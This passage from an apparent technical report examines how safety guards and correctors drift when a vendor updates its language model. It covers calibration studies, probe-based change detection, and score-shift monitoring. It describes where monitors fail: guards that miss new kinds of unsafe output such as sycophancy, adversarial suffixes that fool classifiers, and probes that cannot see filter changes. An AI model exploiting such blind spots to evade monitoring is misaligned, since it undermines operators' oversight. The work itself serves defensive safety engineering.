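| Only unsafe outputs' log-odds fall by 1, company lowers threshold | 0.77 | 18% | 5.5% |

If all the scores fall by the same amount, a new threshold restores both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate exactly. If only the unsafe outputs' scores fall, they overlap more with the safe outputs' scores, and the company can restore its old miss rate only by tripling its false alarms. Rescaling can recalibrate the scores, but it can't reduce this overlap.

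Safe outputs can also start to score higher, even when the vendor has made its model safer, because many guards judge a response partly by the prompt. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and asked guards to classify only the response. Qwen3Guard's flag rate was 42 percentage points higher after the unsafe prompts. The increase was 31 points for WildGuard, 6 for LLaDA-Guard, and almost zero for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses. Liu and colleagues saw the same tendency with blank responses. Llama-Guard3 gave them an average "safe" probability of 63% after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones.

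Suppose a vendor trains its model to give safe answers to harmful requests. Many answers that used to be unsafe become safe, but a guard of this kind keeps flagging many of them because the prompts are harmful. The update lowers the base rate and raises the false alarm rate, so the base-rate formula alone would give the wrong correction.

### When new kinds of unsafe output appear

A corrector trained to catch instructions for violence or dangerous chemicals would probably have scored the sycophantic answers from GPT-4o's April 2025 update about as low as ordinary friendly answers. MOS failed to correct the cold bias of 2012 for a similar reason, because its equations predated the bias.

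A vendor update can greatly increase a corrector's miss rate. Suppose a corrector misses 10% of the unsafe outputs it was trained on and stops 1% of safe outputs. An update then adds a new kind of unsafe output that the corrector can't tell from safe text, so it stops 1% of those and misses the other 99%. If the new kind makes up a fifth of all unsafe outputs, the overall miss rate rises from 10% to about 28%. Lowering the threshold would help little, because stopping half of the new kind would mean stopping half of all safe outputs.

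Rescaling doesn't help here either. The company needs labelled examples of the new kind to retrain the corrector or add another. It may also have to extend its labelling policy. If the policy doesn't cover flattery that encourages rash decisions, reviewers will label those answers safe, and the corrector will look fine on the company's own tests.

A rewriting corrector such as Aligner has no score to rescale. If the vendor model's mistakes change, engineers have to check whether the rewriter still fixes them, and retrain it if it doesn't. If the base rate falls, more of the answers the rewriter receives need no change, so engineers should also check how often it makes a good answer worse.

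### How much guards' calibration varies

Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on responses from ten models, and every guard's expected calibration error (ECE) varied with the model that wrote the responses. Llama-Guard2's ECE was 5.8% on Qwen's jailbreak responses and 39.4% on Zephyr's. The gap between a guard's lowest and highest ECE ranged from 12 percentage points for MD-Judge to 39 for the original Llama-Guard.

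The samples were small, with 62 responses from Qwen, 33 from Zephyr and no more than 69 from any model, and Liu and colleagues divided the confidence scale into 15 groups. With so few responses, even a perfectly calibrated guard would have an ECE above zero. By a rough calculation, its ECE on 33 responses would be about 3% if it were 95% confident in every verdict, and about 15% if its confidence were spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain an ECE of 39.4%, but it could explain a difference of a few points between two response models. Seven of the nine guards had their lowest ECE on Qwen's responses, which may be because Qwen's responses are easier to judge in general or because these 62 happened to be easy.

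Liu and colleagues fitted a single temperature for each guard on a separate dataset, but the guards' calibration still differed depending on which model wrote the responses. Llama-Guard2's expected calibration error was 5.3% on Qwen's responses and 36.5% on Zephyr's.

Training data may matter more. Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on one model's responses generalize less well. WildGuard and the two HarmBench guards, which were trained on responses from several models, had average ECEs of 19% to 20% across the ten response models, compared with 25% to 32% for the Llama-Guard and Aegis guards. The HarmBench guards had an advantage because the test responses came from the validation set their developers had used, but WildGuard did about as well without it. A company that expects its vendor model to change should probably prefer a guard trained on many models' outputs.

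Newer guards are uneven too. In 2026 Lek and colleagues measured 13 guards on seven datasets, including these six:

| Guard | Average ECE | Lowest on any dataset | Highest on any dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 1.9% | 16.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 2.5% | 26.6% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 2.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 3.4% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3.2% | 26.9% |
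| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 3.3% | 65.4% |

LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average of the 13 and Granite Guardian 2B the highest. Llama Guard 4 was worse calibrated than its predecessor. All six guards in the table had their lowest ECE on the same dataset, XSTest-Response, so a company that tested only on it would have thought any of them excellent. Granite Guardian's 65.4% came from a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". The datasets differ in prompts, labelling rules and base rates as well as in who wrote the text, so these figures show that calibration is fragile but can't isolate the effect of changing the vendor model.

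Ranking may survive such shifts better than calibration does. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trained models to estimate the probability that a guard's verdict was correct, using 13 datasets and always testing on one left out of training. The best ECE for any pairing of model and guard was 20.6%, which is very poor. But in the same pairing, a correct verdict scored higher than an incorrect one 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The highest-scoring fifth of verdicts were correct about 37 percentage points more often than the lowest-scoring fifth. These models judged guards' verdicts rather than acting as guards, but if guards behave similarly, rescaling could repair a good part of the damage from an ordinary update.

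### A simulation of drifting embeddings

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, reach a much more alarming conclusion about classifiers that read embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model computes to represent a text. They computed embeddings of 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, with two Qwen models. They then trained a linear classifier on the embeddings. Such a classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Finally, they disturbed the embeddings to imitate a model update, while keeping the classifier unchanged.

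Without noise in the embeddings, the classifier scored a toxic comment above a safe one 85% to 90% of the time. At a noise level of 0.028, this fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Expected calibration error rose from 1.2% to 22.6% at the highest noise level. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier's confidence was above 0.8 in 72% of its errors. Sahoo and colleagues describe a noise level of 0.02 as shifting the embedding's direction by about 1 degree, and conclude that companies must retrain safety classifiers with every model update.

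The noise turned the embeddings by much more than 1 degree. Sahoo and colleagues scaled each embedding to a length of 1, then added independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of its 896 numbers. The total length of that noise is about 0.02 × √896, or 0.60. In so many dimensions, random noise is nearly always almost at right angles to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 0.60. The figure of 1 degree would be right if 0.02 were the total length of the noise. Turning the embedding by only 1 degree would take noise of about 0.0006 per number. At 0.028 per number, where the classifier already did no better than chance, the angle is about 40 degrees.

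The noise was also large compared with how much the embeddings vary from text to text. Each embedding has a length of 1, so its numbers typically vary by no more than about 0.033, and noise of 0.02 is at least 60% of that. It is not surprising that a classifier fails when most of its inputs are this noisy.

Sahoo and colleagues attribute the collapse to a low signal-to-noise ratio. They calculate a ratio of 2.79 at a noise level of 0.02 and say classification falls to chance below about 3. But by their formula, a ratio of 2.79 means noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 against a signal of 1, which would reverse only about 5% of verdicts.

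Sahoo and colleagues report that ranking also fell to around 50% in a variant where they moved every embedding by the same small step in the same direction. This result is harder to accept. For a linear classifier, the step adds the same amount to every score, and scaling the embeddings back to a length of 1 changes this only slightly, so the comments should stay in nearly the same order. The threshold might be wrong, but an offset would fix that. At 0.15, the top of the range in their main experiments, the common step turns an embedding by at most 9 degrees and the random noise turns it by about 77, so there is no obvious reason for both to do the same damage. Their code may do something different from their formulas.

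They also report that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes toxic and safe comments harder to separate. But they compared an untuned model with 0.6 billion parameters to a tuned one with 4 billion, so the difference could come from size.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings in other ways, and they list the size of real drift as an open question. An update usually moves similar texts in similar ways, but their main experiment gave each text its own random noise. The result also doesn't directly apply to a guard that reads the vendor model's text, because that guard never sees the vendor's embeddings. It matters more for a corrector built on vendor-supplied embeddings. One of the models Faulkner and colleagues tested reads embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and it could fail if OpenAI changed that embedding model.

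The finding about confidence is more believable, because it follows from how the classifier works. The classifier's confidence depends on how far the total is from zero. Noise can move a total to the other side of zero and leave it at least as far away, so the classifier can be wrong and still be confident. A company that monitors only its deployed corrector's average confidence could therefore miss a serious failure.

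Liu et al. compared response models, Lek et al. and Faulkner et al. compared datasets, and Sahoo et al. simulated drift. None of them measured a corrector before and after a real vendor update. The Weather Service did the equivalent in 2001, when it applied the same equations to output from two versions of its model for the same dates. To do this for a safety corrector, researchers would have to send the same prompts to two snapshots of the vendor's model, label both sets of outputs, and run an unchanged corrector on both.

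## Detecting that the vendor's model has changed

Unlike the Weather Service in 2001, a vendor's customer may get no warning of a change and have to detect it from the model's answers alone. The cheapest way to do this is to send the model the same inputs, called probes, at regular intervals.

### Why the inputs must stay fixed

A company could watch its live traffic for signs that the model has changed, but changes in what users ask can produce the same signs. Suppose the corrector in a household-advice assistant blocks 1% of answers in March and 2% in May. The vendor may have changed the model, or more users may be asking about weedkiller and wasp nests because it is spring. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that the prompts users send to a deployed model change considerably over time, so the second explanation is always plausible.

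If a company always sends the same prompt with the same settings, a lasting shift in the answers must come from the vendor's side. The company has to freeze its own part too, including any system prompt it sends with the test prompt. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses the same idea on a related problem. Many companies have one language model judge the output of another, and when the scores fall they can't tell whether the product got worse or the judge changed. Li has the judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items at regular intervals. New users and product changes can't affect those items, so their scores can shift only if the judge changes.

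Abraham and Bucknall point out that a probe can't distinguish a change to a closed vendor's model from a change in how the vendor runs it. An alarm is worth following up in either case.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Most models choose each token partly at random, so a different answer to the same prompt doesn't prove that anything has changed. The sampling temperature controls how random the choice is. The vendor's model divides its logits by this temperature before picking a token, much as temperature scaling divides a guard's logits. At temperature 1 the model picks tokens according to its own probabilities, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one.

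Even at temperature 0, answers to the same prompt vary. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch. The batch size rises and falls with the server's load, and it can change the order in which the server adds up the numbers for each request. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation in answers to these changes in batch size. Willison (2025) quotes the article's point that the problem is not confined to GPUs. Successive requests may also go to different machines.

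Detecting a change means testing whether today's answers differ from earlier ones by more than an unchanged model's answers usually differ from each other. Some vendors also provide clues. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that OpenAI has provided a field called system_fingerprint to help customers track changes on OpenAI's side. Logging this field takes little effort, but a company that relies on it still depends on the vendor to disclose changes.

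### Log-probability tracking

Some interfaces return the probabilities behind each token as well as the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap test that uses these probabilities to detect model changes. The test sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output, and records the log probabilities (natural logarithms of the probabilities) of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. It repeats this several times, then does the same at a later date. If a token is missing from one response's list, the test assigns it the lowest value in that list.

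Next they average each token's log probabilities within each period and take the mean absolute difference between the two periods. With n tokens, and with a_i and b_i as the earlier and later averages for token i,

S = (1/n) × Σ |a_i − b_i|

Here is an invented example with three requests in each period and two tokens:

| | "Hello" | "Hi" |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier requests | −0.50, −0.52, −0.51 | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22 |
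| Earlier average | −0.51 | −1.20 |
| Later requests | −0.60, −0.61, −0.59 | −1.05, −1.03, −1.07 |
| Later average | −0.60 | −1.05 |
| Absolute difference | 0.09 | 0.15 |

So S = (0.09 + 0.15)/2 = 0.12. To judge whether this is large, Chauvin and colleagues use a permutation test. They pool all the responses, split them at random into two new groups, and recalculate S. If the model hasn't changed, the real split by date should look like any other. The p-value is the share of splits that give an S at least as large as the real one. Six responses can form two groups of three in 20 ways, counting which group comes first. Only the real split and the same split with its groups swapped give 0.12, and the other 18 give 0.06 or less, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. This is the lowest possible p-value with three requests per period. With the ten per period that Chauvin and colleagues used in their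 benchmark, it can fall to about 0.00001.

Log probabilities make small changes much easier to detect. In the example, the probability of "Hello" fell from 60% to 55%. A company that could see only the chosen words would need about 1,500 answers from each period to detect that drop reliably.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some (trained them further, for 1 to 512 steps), deleted weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They compared their test with two others. One gives the model 100 algebra questions and compares its accuracy on each. The other, from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), compares samples of generated text. They scored each test by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a changed model produces a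 larger test statistic than an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra exam | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Sampled text | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for log probabilities and the exam overlap considerably, so the clear advantage of log probabilities is their lower cost. They also seemed better at detecting slight changes. When Chauvin and colleagues deleted weights, their test still reached an AUC of 0.9 with about a thousandth of the weights removed, while the exam needed about a sixteenth removed. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, was hard for every method to detect. Using a longer, 33-token prompt raised the AUC by only about one percentage point.

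The yearly costs assume one response to each prompt per hour, so a test that needs ten new responses to each prompt would take ten hours to collect them. Collecting ten every hour would cost ten times as much, which is still only $1.40 a year for log probabilities.

### What the field study found

Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints run by ten providers, for more than four months in 2025. They could not know when an endpoint had really changed, so they set a strict rule for reporting changes. Each hour they compared the latest 24 responses with the previous 24, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

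Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. Fireworks had the highest rate, 2.2 per endpoint per year. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

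None of the 37 was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This is mildly reassuring about proprietary snapshots, but it is weak evidence. The OpenAI endpoints add up to only 6.9 endpoint-years. If they changed independently, seeing no change in that time would be compatible with a true rate as high as 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, or about one every two years. They probably don't change independently, since one vendor runs them all, and this weakens the evidence further. The alarm rule also ignores small changes. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the change in the example above would not have come close to triggering an alarm.

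The study's sample of ten providers also leaves out Anthropic and Google, so it could not have detected the infrastructure faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025. The study does show that a host can change an open model without changing its name, and that some hosts do so often. For proprietary models, it shows only that large shifts in answers to a harmless one-letter prompt were rare at OpenAI over a few months.

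### Border inputs for text-only interfaces

Most interfaces don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues requested them from the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and only 23% supplied them. For the rest, much the same team developed a test that needs only text, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

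It relies on border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. Suppose token A's logit exceeds token B's by d, and no other token is close. At sampling temperature T,

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

When tokens A and B have equal logits, the model picks each half the time. Suppose a small update raises A's logit by 0.01 relative to B's. At temperature 1, p(A) moves from 50% to 50.25%, and a company would need roughly 600,000 answers from each version to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, p(A) jumps to 99.995%, and a handful of answers will show that B has disappeared. But if A already leads by 2, as it might on an ordinary prompt, the model always picks A at low temperature, both before and after the update, so the probe can't detect the change. The paper proves that as temperature falls towards zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for a small change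 grows without limit if the top tokens are tied and shrinks to zero if one token leads.

Exact ties between two answers should almost never occur, but rounding and batching blur near-ties enough for the model to give both. To find prompts where this happens, called border inputs, the researchers send random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep any that get more than one answer. If two answers are equally likely, three tries will produce both 75% of the time. On most production endpoints, the researchers needed fewer than 1,500 requests to find a border input. When they searched 131 endpoints with 1,000 prompts each, they found at least one on 73% of them.

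The company then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference, and later collects three new answers to each. On altered versions of nine open models, this method achieved an AUC of 0.9. Repeating all 15 requests every hour cost $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative reached an AUC of 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

In a live trial, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Monitoring one of these endpoints hourly would cost $0.52 a year. But the researchers chose cheap endpoints, so the trial offers little evidence about the expensive proprietary models that many companies build on.

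Those models can also be harder to probe this way. Many reason at length before they answer, and if the interface hides the reasoning, the customer never sees the first token. The search failed for this reason on two endpoints. Some models also don't let customers lower the temperature, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes about GPT-5. Border inputs tend to carry over between hosts of the same model but not to other models, so a company has to search for new ones after a major update.

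### Questions with a few possible answers

Another kind of text-only probe works at ordinary sampling temperatures. When asked to name a random number or colour, language models give some answers much more often than others, and the most common answers differ between models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five such questions to check whether resellers supply the model they advertise. They collect 1,000 answers to each question from a trusted source, usually the vendor's own interface, and later compare them with 50 new answers per question from the reseller.

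A chi-squared test measures how far the counts stray from what one shared distribution would produce. Suppose a model first answers "blue" 800 times and "green" 200 times, and later answers "blue" 30 times and "green" 20 times. Across all the answers, 79% are "blue", so the expected count is about 39.5 of the 50 later ones. The test divides each squared gap between actual and expected counts by the expected count, then adds the results. The total is 11.5, and a total this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 10,000. Miao and colleagues then combine the five p-values in a way that lets one very small value dominate.

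One study tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, by substituting each for every other. For the four models examined most closely, more than 99.5% of decisions about whether the model had been replaced were correct. That average weights detecting substitutes 15 times as heavily as recognizing the right model, so the false alarm rate could be as high as 8%. Some pairs were successive versions, such as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but the study did not include minor updates of a single version. A round of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the reference answers cost at most $0.96.

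The answers also shift when someone changes the system prompt or decoding settings. This is a nuisance for an auditor looking for substituted models but useful to the owner of a corrector, although the test detects some changes less reliably than others. GPT-6 Sol failed the test every time under larger changes, such as a new persona. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt.

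*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) tests ten such questions in four languages on 165 models and shows how accuracy depends on the number of requests. At the setting where misses and false alarms are equally common, both rates were 7.3% with all 40 combinations of question and language, and 10.6% with eight combinations (about 120 requests). Either rate would be far too high for an hourly alarm. Bruckner also had to exclude models whose reasoning can't be switched off, and found that several vendors reject requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output.

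Obscure facts can serve the same purpose. *KBF* (2026) looks for questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, which that model answers consistently but other models often answer differently. Other models matched the recorded answers to these questions 44% to 79% of the time, compared with 78% to 96% for common facts. Questions beyond the edge were useless because the model matched its own earlier answers less than half the time. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same approach to the tools a model chooses when acting as an agent, which would suit a company that builds on a vendor's agent toolkit.

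### Tests that need a trusted copy

Several well-known tests were designed for open-weight models, where an auditor can run the genuine model and compare a host's version with it. Gao and colleagues' test needs only text from both sides. It counts the positions at which two completions of the same prompt have the same character or token, and calculates

distance = average match within the old sample + average match within the new sample − 2 × average match between the samples

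If completions match in 30 positions on average within each sample but in only 24 across the two samples, the distance between the samples is 30 + 30 − 2 × 24 = 12. With ten completions for each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected models with rounded weights or watermarked output 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024, it showed that 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released.

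*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports less success with small changes. The test detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. The paper also reports large distances between copies of the same model on different serving software. Together with the AUC of 0.670 above, these results suggest that comparing sampled text is good for catching a replaced model but unreliable for catching a subtle update.

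Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, get more information from each request to the host by generating most of the answers on a local copy of the genuine model. For each prompt, they take one answer from the host and 100 from the local copy, then use the genuine model's probabilities to rank the answers by how typical they are. If the two models are the same, the host's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. The test did better than Gao and colleagues' on most models rounded to four bits, but neither could reliably detect eight-bit rounding in Gemma or Mistral. It was also less easily misled by formatting. When one host dropped the space at the start of each answer, that alone made Gao and colleagues' text comparison raise an alarm every time.

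*DiFR* (2025) sorts such tests by what they require. Gao and colleagues' test needs only samples from a trusted source, while Zhu and colleagues' also needs the genuine model's internal probabilities. A customer of a proprietary model has no copy of it, so they can't run the second test. They can still run the first, using samples collected earlier from the same interface as the trusted source.

But a company can't collect that sample after the change. The best time to record it is when engineers gather the outputs to which they fit the corrector, because they need to know whether the model has changed since then. Comparing each day's outputs only with the previous day's can miss a gradual rollout, in which no single step is large. It is safer to compare them with the original sample as well, and to replace that sample only after checking or refitting the corrector.

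### Choosing probes

The choice depends mainly on what the interface returns. The first two costs below are for hourly probing at GPT-4.1 prices, and the third is for daily probing of the four models that Miao and colleagues priced.

| What the interface allows | Probe | Cost per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | The letter "x", one request an hour | $0.14 | Few interfaces return them |
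| Text with a visible first token, temperature 0 | Five border inputs, 15 requests an hour | $2.2 | Needs a new search after major updates |
| Text only | Five questions with a few possible answers, 250 requests a day | $1 to $18 | Untested on minor updates |

These sums are so small that most companies should choose by sensitivity rather than price. A company that wants a broader check can use the system described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026). It sends 800 short requests every few hours, converts the answers to embeddings and compares these with a baseline. In controlled trials, it detected a new model version, new serving software and eight-bit rounding at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

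### False alarms from frequent testing

A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run every hour for a year (8,760 times) on a model that never changes, would produce about 438 false alarms. To get that down to about one a year, a company would have to act only on p-values below 0.0001, and a permutation test needs at least 10,000 shuffles to measure one that small. Border inputs also produce false alarms. Three answers to an evenly tied prompt all agree a quarter of the time by chance, so a company that checked five such prompts and raised an alarm whenever one of a prompt's two usual answers was missing would get false alarms in most hours. In the live trial, the researchers averaged over the five prompts and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

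Li tested the common industry practice of recalculating a test at the 5% level on recent data each time a new observation arrives. It raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Stricter rules take longer to detect real changes, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this trade-off between false alarms and delay as the central problem of monitoring.

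Li uses a method that lets a company check the results as often as it likes, as do Leshin and colleagues. It works like a series of bets that the model has changed. The company starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each test by a factor that averages 1 if nothing has changed. One standard factor is 1/(2√p), so a p-value of 0.04 multiplies the score by 2.5 and a p-value of 1 halves it. If nothing has changed, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the company watches. Four tests in a row with p-values of 0.04, none remarkable alone, would take the score to 39 and raise the alarm.

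The guarantee requires each p-value to be valid regardless of the earlier ones, which is only approximately true if every test reuses the same small reference sample. Long quiet periods also shrink the score, which delays the next alarm. Restarting the score every month fixes this but can cause up to 0.6 false alarms a year.

No statistical rule can prevent alarms about real but unimportant changes. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. At another host, DeepInfra, nearly every check of one model triggered an alarm. Before relying on its probes, a company should run them for a few weeks to learn how much its vendor's answers normally vary.

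### What harmless probes miss

The prompt "x" contains nothing that would trigger a safety filter. A vendor could tighten or remove a filter, or start routing medical questions to a different model, without changing the answer to "x". Prompts that ask for a random number or a favourite colour have the same limitation. A corrector's owner therefore also needs probes on sensitive subjects.

Dai, Lurie and colleagues ran such probes on a large scale for *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). Every two weeks they asked models to repeat 3,121 fixed Wikipedia texts on 421 social and political topics, and counted refusals. Overall refusal rates were low, between 1.2% and 3.9%, but the probes detected two changes that OpenAI had not announced: GPT-4.1's refusals of texts related to Israel rose substantially in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing texts on medication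 abortion in early September.

That same August, Chauvin and colleagues were recording GPT-4.1's response to the prompt "x", and they reported no change at any OpenAI endpoint. Both results could be correct if OpenAI changed only how the model or its filters handled certain subjects. The results don't prove that it did, because each topic had only about ten texts and a few refusals could be chance.

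In the study, GPT-5 sometimes refused by returning an error code that OpenAI's documentation did not list, so a company should log errors as well as text. In the first round, 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals cited the length of the text. Short probes avoid such refusals, which have little to do with safety.

Sensitive probes need many more answers than border inputs do. To detect reliably that refusals on a set of prompts have risen from 10% to 20%, a company needs about 200 answers from before the change and 200 from after it. It might use 40 prompts close to its product's riskiest subjects, such as mixing cleaning products, and send each one five times. With 100 tokens in and 300 out per request, a round would cost about $0.64 at GPT-6 Sol's prices in September 2026, and weekly rounds would cost roughly $33 a year.

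The number of requests also matters for faults that affect only part of the traffic. If each request had the same independent chance of being misrouted, three probes sent at the 16% peak of Anthropic's 2025 routing error would all have missed the fault 59% of the time, and 15 would all have missed it 7% of the time. Even a misrouted probe would have revealed the fault only if its answer looked different.

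## Measuring whether the corrector's errors have changed

Probes can detect a change in the vendor's model, but they can't show whether the corrector now makes more mistakes. An update can reduce errors, as the 2001 weather model upgrade did for February's corrected temperatures. The corrector can also make more mistakes while the vendor's model stays the same, for instance when users start asking about subjects the corrector has always handled badly.

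The only direct way to measure errors is to label outputs, which takes a lot of work because someone has to read them. The corrector already produces scores, so getting them takes no extra work. A company can therefore use probes and scores to decide when to label more outputs.

### Reading probes and scores together

| | Scores look the same | Scores have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Probes unchanged | Probably nothing important has happened. Keep labelling a small sample on a fixed schedule. | Users may be asking different things, or the corrector itself may have changed. Rescore saved outputs, then compare scores topic by topic. |
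| Probes changed | The update may be harmless, or it may have added unsafe outputs that the corrector can't recognize. Label a sample that includes low-scoring outputs. | The update has probably affected the outputs that the corrector receives. Label a sample at once and prepare to refit. |

If the scores have changed but the probe results haven't, engineers should check the corrector first. If the company rents its guard model, the guard's vendor may have updated it. Engineers can find out by rescoring a few hundred saved outputs, which should get nearly the same scores as before. If they do, engineers should then compare scores within each topic. If answers about weedkiller score as they always did but there are more of them, the users have changed. If the scores within topics have changed, the model's vendor may have changed something the probes don't cover, such as a filter on medical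 questions.

Steady scores may not be good news when the probes have changed. A company watching only its scores would probably have missed GPT-4o's sycophantic answers in April 2025.

### Comparing scores with a frozen reference

To decide whether scores have changed, engineers can save a set of scores from when they fitted the corrector and compare recent scores with it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is a standard measure for this. For every possible score, it takes the share of outputs at or below that score in each set, and finds the largest gap between the two shares:

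D = largest value of |recent share at or below x − reference share at or below x|

Here is an invented example with 100 recent outputs:

| Score | Reference outputs at or below it | Recent outputs at or below it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 71% | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | 92% | 78% | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 96% | 90% | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 98% | 97% | 0.01 |

If the gap is no larger at any other score, D is 0.14. When 100 scores are compared once with a very large reference set, D exceeds about 0.136 by chance alone in 5% of cases, so 0.14 is just large enough to be suspicious. A company that repeats the comparison after every output needs a higher limit.

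The distance, D, has a serious weakness for safety work. Apart from random variation, it can't be larger than the share of outputs whose scores have moved. If an update affects only the 1% of outputs that are unsafe, D rises by at most 0.01, and the company would need about 18,500 recent scores to distinguish a gap that small from chance. But if an update makes every answer a little longer and moves most safe scores from 0.02 to 0.04, D could be very large even though a corrector with a threshold of 0.9 would make the same decisions.

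### A test on four safety classifiers

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested this kind of monitoring on two small classifiers and two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each classifier scored streams of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of one of five other types: paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish, harmful passages inside long texts, real jailbreaks, and harmful requests with a computer-generated suffix designed to fool a classifier. Leong ran each pairing of classifier and prompt type 20 times with a window of 100 recent scores and 20 times with a window of 200, for a total of 800 runs.

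To set the alarm limit, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest distance in each, and chose a limit that only the top 3% would exceed. A run counted as a success if the alarm came after the switch and a matching stream without a switch triggered no alarm. The monitor succeeded in 86.8% of runs. It eventually raised an alarm in every stream that had a switch, so all the failures were false alarms. With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the switch.

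The delay depended on both the classifier and the kind of prompt. With ShieldGemma's scores, detecting paraphrased requests took 86 prompts, but detecting the suffixes took only 28. For one of the small classifiers, paraphrases were easier to detect than suffixes, so a delay measured on one classifier is a poor guide to the delay on another.

We can learn little about lost accuracy from these results. Leong switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have changed sharply. The monitor also reacted to harmless text. Leong's software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless padding in two-thirds of the long texts, but the alarm came about as quickly for the long texts as for the other kinds. Finally, the classifiers were scoring users' prompts, while a safety corrector scores a model's answers.

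A vendor update would usually be much subtler. In a simulation where only some prompts were affected, the change had to affect at least 20% of them for a window of 100 to detect it at least 80% of the time. A cumulative sum, which adds up small excesses over a long run of scores, could detect a change affecting 4% of prompts, but it took about 930 prompts.

Ordinary variety in traffic can also cause false alarms. Leong set the alarm limit for one classifier using prompts from a single source, then added harmless programming questions, creative writing and long conversations. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. The cumulative sum's false alarm rate on such traffic reached 100% in one experiment but barely changed in another.

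A company should therefore set its limit using its own traffic, from a period long enough to include weekends and busy seasons. Leong recommends updating the reference regularly in long deployments so that gradual, harmless changes don't trigger alarms. But regular updates can also hide a gradual decline in safety, so the original reference is worth keeping too.

### Automatic reweighting

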